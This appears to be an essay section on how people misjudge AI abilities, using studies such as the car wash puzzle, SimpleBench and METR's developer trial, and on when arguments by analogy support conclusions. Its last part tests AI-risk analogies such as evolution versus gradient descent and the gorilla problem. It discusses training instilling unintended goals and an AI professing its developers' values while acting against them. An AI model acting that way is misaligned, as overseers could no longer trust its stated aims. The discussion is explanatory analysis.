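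The stronger model still gives twice as many right answers as the weaker one. If a right answer earns one dollar and a wrong one costs c dollars, then on three questions, one from each subject, the stronger model earns 2 − c dollars and the weaker one earns 1 dollar. The weaker model is the better choice only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one earns.

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments through an online survey. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI tests, in subjects such as law, chemistry and logical puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change the estimate.

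For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. BERT predicted these changes much better than a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right, which suggests that people generalize in consistent ways. Its predictions suggest that people are more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46 percent and 32 percent.

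These generalizations sometimes failed badly. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly calculate an economic quantity, participants became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. The model also worked out one football player's position after several swaps, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle about another player.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' answers, with 1 being a perfect match. They varied how much a mistake mattered. A user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 99 from a wrong one should rely on the model only when at least 99 percent confident that it will be right. If the gain and loss are equal, 50 percent is enough.

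| Confidence the user needs | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the first two levels and the worst at the last, where the small model Alpaca was best. This result is the basis for the claim that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious.

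The claim is less secure than it sounds. When a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. That doubt averages about 39 percent for Alpaca and 38 percent for GPT-4. This small difference rests on 500 random pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT predicted, because the researchers did not ask people about each of the eight models. The score also does not reward GPT-4 for making fewer mistakes than Alpaca.

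A smaller comparison in the same study supports the general idea more directly. Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict answers to questions in high school chemistry and logical deduction, without telling them whether the answers came from a person or an AI. The predictions were more accurate for people than for AI. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy for people, but this connection was much less clear for language models.

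### What people project onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people assume that whatever is difficult for humans is difficult for AI. They took 414 maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by how many adults got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82 percent, compared with 67 percent for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so people could learn no more about it from a mistake on an easy problem than from a mistake on a hard one.

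For every ten percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's by 3.2. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Although human difficulty did not help predict ChatGPT's performance, participants still relied on it, giving it less weight than they did when judging people.

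In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a human or an AI and saw the result. Humans got 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But 34 percent of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a nameless "black box".

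Using the AI for everything is a fairly small mistake. Over ten easy and ten hard problems, it gives 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for never using the AI.

One odd mistake could easily lead to such a refusal. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some wrong answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Other parents had rated the wrong answers as equally useless, but some mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless but on the subject, whereas advice on baby food seems absurd. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49 percent of the parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent after seeing absurd ones.

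People also expect an AI to be about equally good at different things. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 participants answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set of 12, they estimated their own score and the score of another person or an AI. Those who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less from subject to subject.

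Feedback helped only partly. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate in each subject as the people in the experiment. After seeing the results of 15 sets, participants judging the more accurate partners still rated the AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person. A tendency to see AI as good or bad at everything also makes it easy to overlook the subjects it is weak in.

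Newer evidence shows that people project their tastes onto AI, as well as their ideas of difficulty. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, waiting, sharing money and playing against others. They then asked the same people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and paid a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the AI to choose as they had, so cautious people tended to predict cautious choices.

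People project themselves onto other people about as strongly as onto AI, but this does less harm because other people are more like them. He and colleagues found no sign that experience with AI made the predictions more accurate. They also show with a mathematical model that making an AI's choices more like people's could leave some users worse off, because those who already overestimate how much the AI is like them may hand over decisions they should have kept.

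It is unclear how well these findings apply to the models of late 2026, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old and a newer model may fail far fewer easy problems. But a better model won't necessarily stop people from judging AI by what humans can do. If it succeeds at nearly everything they try, they have more reason to trust it with the next task and less practice at noticing where it fails.

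### The object on the table

Sceptics have often argued that language models lack common sense about physical things, and some have given examples that anyone could later check. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

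The prediction failed 14 months later, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The model could answer the question easily, although nearly all of its training text predated the interview. GPT-4 could also handle images, but models trained only on text can now answer the question too.

LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes down that an object on a table moves when the table does. But people do write about waiters carrying drinks on trays and coffee spilling when somebody bumps a table. A model predicting the next word in thousands of such passages makes fewer errors if it learns the regularity behind them. LeCun was wrong to assume that a fact children learn by watching and touching things cannot be learned another way.

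He made a broader version of the argument in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. That is 50 times as much data as a large language model's training text, which comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes and would take a person 170,000 years to read.

This comparison does not show which facts are missing from the text. Most of what a child sees each second is almost identical to what it saw the second before, while a page of text may sum up years of someone's experience. The argument is stronger for skills. A model can predict that a cup will slide with the table and still be unable to guide a robot's hand to catch it. The slow progress of robots in messy surroundings fits LeCun's view better than the table example does.

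### The car wash question

In February 2026, people began sharing a puzzle on social media. Someone wants to get their car washed, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four AI assistants in the original post recommended walking. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* describes sceptics who saw this as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all.

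In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a company that sells access to many of them. When asked once, 42 wrongly said to walk. When each was asked ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right.

The sceptics also have to show that the wrong answer reveals a lack of common sense, and that a lack of common sense means a lack of intelligence. Wunderlich also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 28.5 percent chose to walk. They probably knew that they had to bring the car to wash it, but noticed the short distance and answered too fast. If a wrong answer does not prove that a person is ignorant, the sceptics need further evidence to show that a model is.

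There is good evidence that at least one model had the knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed all 20 times when asked the plain question. When Jo told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85 percent of the time. Giving it extra facts about the car and where it was parked helped less than making it state the goal, raising the figure only to 30 percent.

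The plain question therefore measures how the model responds to a careless prompt, which is worth knowing but is not a measure of its capability. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 trials with Jo's instructions alone. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, like those companies use in their products, it was right in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. A business that had tested only the short version would have greatly overestimated how often the model would be right with the longer prompts.

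Later models did better, though not steadily. In May 2026, chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* found that every GPT model tested failed with its "thinking" setting off, and that all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. This setting lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. A new model from the French company Mistral did worse than the one it replaced. In a later poll, Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose to drive.

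Claude Fable 5 called the puzzle "a classic trick question", so the puzzle may have been in its training data. A model can also get the right answer for a bad reason. Wunderlich reports that two Perplexity models recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace those calories causes pollution.

Li and colleagues found a way to separate such lucky answers from good ones. If somebody wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home. A model that takes account of the car should change its answer from driving to walking, while a model that has merely learned to say "drive" will not. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday problems that differ by a small edit, such as moving a lamp instead of a couch, and scored each model by:

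selectivity = share choosing the careful option when needed − share choosing it when not needed

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the careful option every time it was needed and 18 percent of the time when it was not. The difference between these rates, its selectivity, was 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 (0.92 − 0.31). The people who rated the problems scored 0.87, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.88, did better. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the researchers kept only problems on which most of the raters agreed.

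They also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Six favoured walking when the car wash was close and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and three kilometres. The need to bring the car made them somewhat more likely to choose driving at every distance, but it was not always enough to make them choose it, as it would be for a person who had thought about it. The seventh chose driving at every distance, mostly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

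These results suggest that the models of early 2026 often knew that a car has to be at the car wash, but did not apply the fact reliably when another detail suggested a different answer. The results do not show that the models were generally weak. A model that fails the car wash question may still be excellent at finding flaws in software, so anyone worried about hacking should test that ability directly.

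### Tests of everyday reasoning

A single puzzle is a poor test once it is famous. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. Nine people who took the test averaged 83.7 percent.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable, scored 81.9 percent, just below the average of the nine people tested. By September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 percent, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). The nine people answered only 25 questions each, about 225 answers in all, so their true average could easily be a few points higher or lower. The safest conclusion is that the best models now do about as well as ordinary people on this test. The claim that it proves AI lacks common sense relies on an old result.

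Models did worse on a harder test in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The test has 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, with added numbers that make them look like arithmetic questions. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time. Eight of the models did so less than 30 percent of the time.

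Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had fooled a strong model during development, so these figures do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. The test is more informative about why models fail. Some models identified the problem and carried on anyway, and GLM-5.1 did so in 86 percent of the cases where it identified the problem. The models could often give the relevant facts when the researchers asked for them without the distracting task.

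Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, published a similar list of failures in January 2020. For example, GPT-2 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if there are two and someone adds another. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which critics find such mistakes, larger models fix them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones. A prediction that GPT-2's successors would never count trophies would have been wrong within a few years. The cycle is a good reason to distrust claims that AI will never do something, but past fixes do not guarantee that the next mistake will be fixed, or fixed soon.

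Some of the remaining gaps involve things people do without instruction, such as improving with practice. Epoch AI had several models play part of a card game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times. The models had the rulebook and were encouraged to take notes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly improved, and all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. On this evidence, one of these models that does a new job fairly well on Monday might be no better at it by Friday, even with notes from the earlier days, though an employer might expect it to improve as a person would.

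### Developers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI helps them with work they know extremely well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, which measures time horizons. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

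Before starting, the developers expected tasks to take 24 percent less time with AI. Afterwards, they thought the tasks had taken 20 percent less time. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

Developers who use AI coding tools find out quickly whether the code runs, and quick feedback is one of the conditions for trusting intuition. They get no such feedback about speed, because they do each task only once, with or without the tool, and can't compare the times. Typing less may also feel like working faster, even if the time saved goes into waiting for the AI and correcting what it wrote.

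The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anything from 2 to 39 percent. The developers were experts working on code they knew better than almost anyone, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar projects. The tools have also improved a great deal since. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the developers felt and what METR measured.

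METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers needed about 4 percent less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

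METR decided to change the experiment's design, and thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. The developers' reluctance to give up their tools is some evidence for that. But the 16 developers in the first trial were also sure that AI was saving them time, when it was slowing them down.

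## How an argument by analogy works and when it gives support

Anyone who expects a model to pass an easy exam because it passed a harder one is reasoning by analogy from a human student (the source) to the model (the target). Both have passed the hard exam, and the student can also do easier work, so the model probably can too. Bad arguments by analogy have the same form. "Same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes this example from Peter Achinstein, says that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid inferences by analogy.

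### Suggesting, explaining and supporting

An analogy can be useful without being evidence. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, because a glowing gas gives off light only at certain frequencies, much as a fork gives off certain notes. The comparison led them to look for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. This was reasonable to try, but they were wrong, and quantum theory later explained the frequencies quite differently. When an analogy is used only to suggest an idea, and the idea turns out to be wrong, the only loss is the time spent testing it.

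Teachers use analogies to explain things they already understand. They compare electric current to water in a pipe, and the comparison works well because the two follow equations of the same form:

voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = flow × resistance

A teacher who compares electric current to water in a pipe can point out where the comparison fails. For instance, a cut wire does not spill current the way a cut pipe spills water. The mistake is to treat an explanation as a proof. The melting ice cube example clearly illustrates what an easy call is, but it does not show that the outcome of building superhuman AI is one.

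Benjamin Franklin used an analogy as evidence in 1749. He listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its crooked path, its noise and its ability to melt metal. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he thought they would probably attract lightning too. He ended by calling for a test ("Let the experiment be made") rather than treating the likeness as proof.

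It is not obvious how an argument by analogy fits Bayes's rule, because most analogies only rearrange facts that people already know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that an analogy can help set a hypothesis's prior probability by showing that the hypothesis is worth taking seriously before anyone has tested it. If so, hearing the same analogy again should not change the probability.

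A newly discovered likeness is new evidence. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. Suppose that nine in ten morphine-like painkillers curl a mouse's tail, and only one in 100 other compounds does. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and seeing a curled tail would raise the probability that a new compound is such a painkiller from 1 percent to 48 percent.

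### From counting likenesses to finding causes

John Stuart Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, and we know both things well, there is a 90 percent chance that they agree in the next one. But the result depends on which properties someone chooses to list. Earth and Mars both circle the sun, receive its light, turn on an axis and have at least one moon, so they agree in four out of four. Someone arguing for life on Mars will tend to list only these, but adding size, temperature, surface water and thickness of air, in which the planets differ, lowers the agreement to four out of eight.

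The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that an analogy needs a causal connection between the features that source and target share and the feature being inferred, rather than a certain number of shared features. She also required that some of the similarities be observable and that nobody had found an essential difference between source and target. Scientists once had good reason to compare heat to a fluid, since it flows from hot places to cold ones. But the fluid was supposed to be conserved, so when they found that heat is not, the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard.

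Her conditions are a little too strict. Franklin's argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve likenesses and the attraction to points. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion. A toy car's weight matters a great deal when predicting the real car's damage in a crash, but not when showing what colour the real car will be.

Gentner, a psychologist who defines analogy by shared relations, gives most weight to relations that are connected to one another, such as a chain of causes and effects. This explains why water and electricity make a better analogy than lemons and gold. But a close match of relations can still mislead. For example, someone might argue that microbes may live on Mars because it is frozen and microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which made it less like Antarctica but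 a better place for life. Matching relations favours life on the frozen Mars of today because it ignores that freezing makes life harder.

Gentner also discusses how people find analogies. She describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked people to argue for a course of action by comparing the situation to another one. Each situation was analogous to a scene in a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also looked like the scene, 70 percent thought of the film and used it, compared with 30 percent when only the underlying relations matched. Outward resemblance can be a useful guide, since things that look alike often work alike, and experts in a subject are better at seeing past it. But the first comparison that comes to mind for something new is probably one that resembles it outwardly, as when people compare a chatbot to a person because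 it writes like one.

### Bartha's two checks

In Bartha's account, the most detailed of the four, whoever makes the argument must first state how the shared features are linked to the further feature in the source. They must then check whether the same link could hold in the target. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) requires that at least one of the features the link depends on is known to be present in the target, and that none is known to be missing. If an argument passes, its conclusion is worth investigating but not necessarily probable.

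Courts reason in much this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who became ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because its carelessness could foreseeably hurt her and she had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose bad repair work made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The original reasoning depended on the woman having had no such chance, so the workman lost even though a crane is as much like a bottle of ginger beer as a lift is.

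### Norton's facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton argues that no general rule of analogy exists, so philosophers who try to reach one by adding conditions will never finish. He thinks a good argument by analogy works because of a particular fact that is true of both source and target, so we should investigate that fact to find out how strong the argument is.

His best example is Galileo, who saw points of light on the dark part of the moon in 1610, just ahead of the advancing edge of the sunlight. The points grew and joined the bright part, as mountain tops on earth catch the morning sun before the plains do. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains. The fact that does the work is that straight rays of sunlight make the shadows in both places. It even gave him the height of the mountains, because a ray that grazes the surface and then strikes a peak forms one side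 of a right-angled triangle:

height = √(radius² + distance²) − radius

Some of the moon's peaks lit up a twentieth of its diameter beyond the edge of the sunlit part. If the moon's radius is rounded to 1,000 miles, those peaks were 100 miles past the edge and about five miles high. Galileo's figure was four miles. The calculation doesn't use the earth, and Norton remarks that a head turning in a lamplit room would have served just as well as the earth for comparison, since the light catches the tip of the nose first. The moon's dark plains also resemble the earth's seas, but they contain no water.

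Physicists in the 1930s compared the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid. In a later textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the likenesses and differences, then checked the comparison's predictions against measurements rather than weighing one list against the other. The analogy was poor for predicting the energy levels of nuclei but much better for predicting when a nucleus will split. According to the model, a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For uranium-238 the figure is 35.6 (92² ÷ 238), which is fairly close to the limit, and uranium is prone to splitting.

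Bartha accepts that no universal rule exists, but replies that the common fact is often what people are trying to discover. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. Even without knowing a general theorem, it is reasonable to guess from this that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have the same total length. The proof can come later. If two edges of a box are unequal, making them equal without changing their sum enlarges the face between them, and so the volume. The largest box must therefore be a cube.

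Bartha's checks help decide whether an idea deserves study, and Norton's question of what fact covers both cases helps decide how far to believe it. Nobody yet knows a fact about minds in general that would support comparisons with superhuman AI the way the geometry of shadows supported the comparison with the moon, so most such comparisons can at best pass Bartha's checks.

### Life on other planets

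In 1785, Reid argued by analogy that living things quite probably inhabit other planets, but he admitted that we know nothing about what those living things are like. Susan Stebbing later found the argument "not unplausible" because it claims so little. Mill seems to have rejected it because so many unknown properties of the planets might matter.

Some of the similarities Reid lists between the earth and the other planets meet Hesse's causal condition. Sunlight feeds nearly all life on earth, and a spinning planet heats more evenly than one that always keeps the same side toward the sun. But these are only a few of the things life needs. The planets also match the earth very well in Gentner's sense, because the same relations of gravity and motion govern them all, but life is not part of that system.

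Bartha's first check causes more trouble, because Reid knew of only one inhabited planet and could not say which of its features had made it so. Biologists today would start with liquid water, a source of energy and certain chemical elements. Once those features are named, the differences between Earth and the other planets are easy to find. Mercury's surface is hot enough by day to melt lead, Jupiter and Saturn have no solid surface, and the air on Mars is so thin that liquid water cannot last long on the ground. Nobody knew this in 1785, so there was no *known* difference to break the argument. This shows a weakness in Bartha's second check, which is easier to pass the less people know about the target. It therefore helps to ask how hard anyone has looked for differences, and nobody can have looked very hard for them in a machine that does not exist yet.

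Another fault in Reid's argument is that it applies equally to all six planets. Norton's question shows why, because the fact covering both cases would have to be something like "planets in such-and-such conditions develop life", and nobody could fill in the conditions. The argument was a good reason to study the planets with a telescope, but a poor one for expecting inhabitants.

### Flapping wings

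Inventors who wanted to fly had a much better source than Reid did, because they could watch birds for as long as they liked. "Birds flap their wings and birds fly" still does not state a link. A gull can hang on a sea breeze without a single wingbeat, so flapping can't be what holds it up. The force that does is

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

where the coefficient depends on the shape and tilt of the wing. The formula requires air to move over the wing, and flapping is only one way to bring that about. By 1799 the English engineer George Cayley had sketched a machine with a fixed wing to hold it up and a separate device to drive it forward.

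A difference in size could also break the analogy. Suppose an inventor builds a copy of a half-kilogram bird with the same proportions but six times the length. The copy weighs 216 times as much, or 108 kilograms, which is about right for a person with a light machine. Its wings have only 36 times the area, so it has to fly √6, or about 2.4, times as fast to stay up. For a given shape, drag in level flight is a fixed fraction of the weight, and the power needed is drag times speed. Each kilogram of the copy must therefore supply 2.4 times as much power as a kilogram of bird, and people have much smaller chest muscles for their weight than birds do. Small flapping toys driven by a rubber band fly well, which is consistent with this explanation.

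The Wright brothers still learned from watching birds, which twist their wing tips to keep their balance, and they built a glider with wings that twisted. But they designed their wings using lift measurements they had made in a wind tunnel, which did not depend on how birds fly.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Hanson's reply

In 2008, Yudkowsky drew a harsher lesson from flying machines. He thought that reasoning from outward likeness was close to magic, like pouring water on the ground to make it rain. An alchemist who puts a yellow glaze on lead because gold is yellow still has lead. A computer can add because its designers understood addition and arranged the transistors to carry it out, not because the beads of solder on its circuit board look a little like the beads of an abacus. In his view, a likeness means little unless the same causes are at work in both things, and someone who knows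 the causes can describe them directly. He made an exception for mathematics, where people can prove what an analogy suggested.

He mainly criticized the idea that an artificial neural network would be intelligent because it resembled the brain. He pointed out that earthworms have neurons too, and wrote that one might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope it would get up and walk.

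That example is less convincing now that large language models, which are neural networks, solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The earthworm still shows that having neurons was a weak reason to expect this. But a conclusion can be true even if the reason given for it is weak, and researchers who followed the analogy found something that worked before anyone could explain why. They can now defend neural networks by pointing to what gradient descent has produced, without mentioning brains.

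The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, objecting to the division of similarities into deep and superficial ones because which features matter depends on the purpose. How hard a hammer hits depends on its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil. Whether it would look good on a wall depends on its colour and texture, and for that purpose it may have more in common with a mask than with another tool. Hanson calls such a selection of features an abstraction, and a good one keeps only the few details that bear on the question. He proposed applying what economists know about innovation and growth to the creation of machine minds, while Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimization.

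Hanson is right that no feature is superficial for every purpose, but it is hard to know which features matter before the outcome is known. People know from long experience with hammers that mass matters and colour does not. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could each say that the other had picked the wrong abstraction. Progress requires finding earlier cases where the two abstractions lead to different predictions and checking which predictions were more accurate.

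### Can anyone do without analogy?

A commenter on *Abstraction, Not Analogy* suspected that all valid reasoning is really analogy, on the grounds that we can only think about something new by matching it to ideas we already have. This is close to true of learning from experience. Someone who expects the next loaf from a bakery to taste like the last one is relying on a likeness between loaves. Even Yudkowsky's case against analogy is partly an analogy, because it reasons from the failures of alchemists to the likely failure of AI designers who think the same way. But the claim is surely too strong for all reasoning, since a proof about boxes doesn't depend on their likeness to anything.

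We can't drop analogy, but not every likeness counts equally. Suppose somebody who knows sheep, dogs and horses sees a goat for the first time, and it has four legs and is brown. They could sensibly conclude that nearly all goats have four legs, but not that nearly all goats are brown, even though the evidence for each conclusion is a single goat. They know from other animals that colour varies a lot within a species, while the number of legs hardly varies. The strength of an analogy comes from this sort of background knowledge. We have plenty of it about loaves and goats but very little about a new kind of mind.

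### Four checks

The four accounts differ on theory, but together they suggest some practical checks. The checks are easiest to see when applied to the argument that a model that has passed a hard exam can also do easier work.

1. Name the link in the source. Students who can do hard problems can usually do easy ones because they learned the easy ones first and built on them.
2. Name the differences that could break the link. A language model did not learn things in that order.
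3. Look for a rival source that points the other way. A pocket calculator divides nine-digit numbers faster than any student, and nobody takes this as a sign that it can do a child's homework.
4. Take the analogy away and see what is left. Without the student, all that remains is the fact that the model passed one exam. An employer who needs to know about the easier work can give the model some of it and check the answers.

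## The main analogies for AI risk, tested one by one

Nobody can test a superhuman AI by giving it tasks, so people often use comparisons to argue about its dangers. Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them in 2023 for LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI and their influence on policy. They range from brains, demons and aliens to weapons and fire. Much of the argument about risk depends on comparisons to four things: evolution, a more capable species, nuclear technology and electricity.

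### Evolution and training

Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving offspring, but it gave them a desire for sex and a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. Those desires led to offspring in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Conditions changed, and people now use contraception and eat ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent similarly keeps whatever produces the rewarded behaviour, so a model may acquire drives that merely accompanied the reward during training.

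Evolution and gradient descent both select for results, and many different motives can produce the same results in a given environment. A contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* calls it an "obvious" fact about learning algorithms that a model trained with a reward need not adopt the reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is. The AI that learned to run to the right when it should have collected a coin is an example of this from outside evolution. The modest conclusion that training can produce the wrong goal therefore does not depend on the analogy.

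Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. They write, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. The differences between evolution and training matter a great deal for this claim. Selection changes genes, and genes shape a brain only indirectly. The human genome's three billion or so letters can hold at most six billion bits, too few to specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in an adult brain. Growth and learning supply the remaining detail, and selection never adjusts what an animal has learned.

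When developers train a network directly, gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training a procedure that then trains a network. The final network could easily have unexpected quirks, but we can infer little from that about a network trained directly.

The ice cream example has its own weakness. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* points out that our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection could not act against a desire for it. Developers, by contrast, can put a model in a tempting situation and penalise the wrong response. But they can do this only for temptations they have thought of, and only if they can recognise the wrong response. A superhuman AI might have options that nobody imagined during its training, just as our ancestors did not imagine ice cream.

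Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a better source, because it also works directly on the connections that determine behaviour. They argue that its results are predictable, so that a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. The example is awkward, because medieval Christians condemned the practice for centuries while merchants and bankers found ways to collect interest under other names. Upbringing seems to have shaped what people called wrong more reliably than what they did when they could profit. An AI that sincerely stated its developers' values and then acted against them would also worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

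*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that AI developers choose the training material and the rewards, as dog breeders choose which dogs have puppies and how the dogs live. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. Developers also have an advantage over parents, because a child's brain can reward bad behaviour, such as humiliating somebody, whatever the parents do. But control over selection does not prevent side effects. Breeders who wanted flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners who love them more.

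| Process | What it adjusts | Who chooses what to reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Nobody | People who use contraception |
| Dog breeding | Genes | The breeder | Mostly friendly dogs, some in poor health |
| Human learning | Connections in the brain | Inborn drives and other people | People who share most of their society's values |
| Gradient descent | The network's weights | The developer | Mostly helpful chatbots, with some bad lapses |

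Some writers match the parts differently. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to what a model learns from the text in its context. Which comparison is better depends on how much of an AI's behaviour comes from weights the developers adjusted and how much from what it learns afterwards. For a chatbot answering a single question, nearly all of it comes from the weights. If an agent worked for months, kept notes and revised its own methods, its developers' influence would be more like that of the genome, and Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison would be stronger.

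People also use evolution to predict a sudden leap in AI's abilities, because human abilities far surpassed other animals' in a very short time. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes this to something specific to evolution. Animals in every generation learned a great deal, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge began to accumulate. AI training already keeps its progress from one step to the next, so it has no similar loss to eliminate. That removes one reason to expect a leap, though there could be others.

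Evolution is a single case, and it differs from AI training in how directly it acts and in who controls it. The analogy is a good reason to look for unintended goals in AI, but it is poor evidence about how common they will be or whether developers can correct them.

### Gorillas and humans

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the worry that humans could put themselves in the same position by building machines more intelligent than they are. The analogy implies that humans' survival would depend on the machines, but not that humans would certainly go extinct. Mountain gorillas had no control over the hunting and forest loss that reduced them to a few hundred by the 1980s, or over the conservation that has since brought their number above 1,000.

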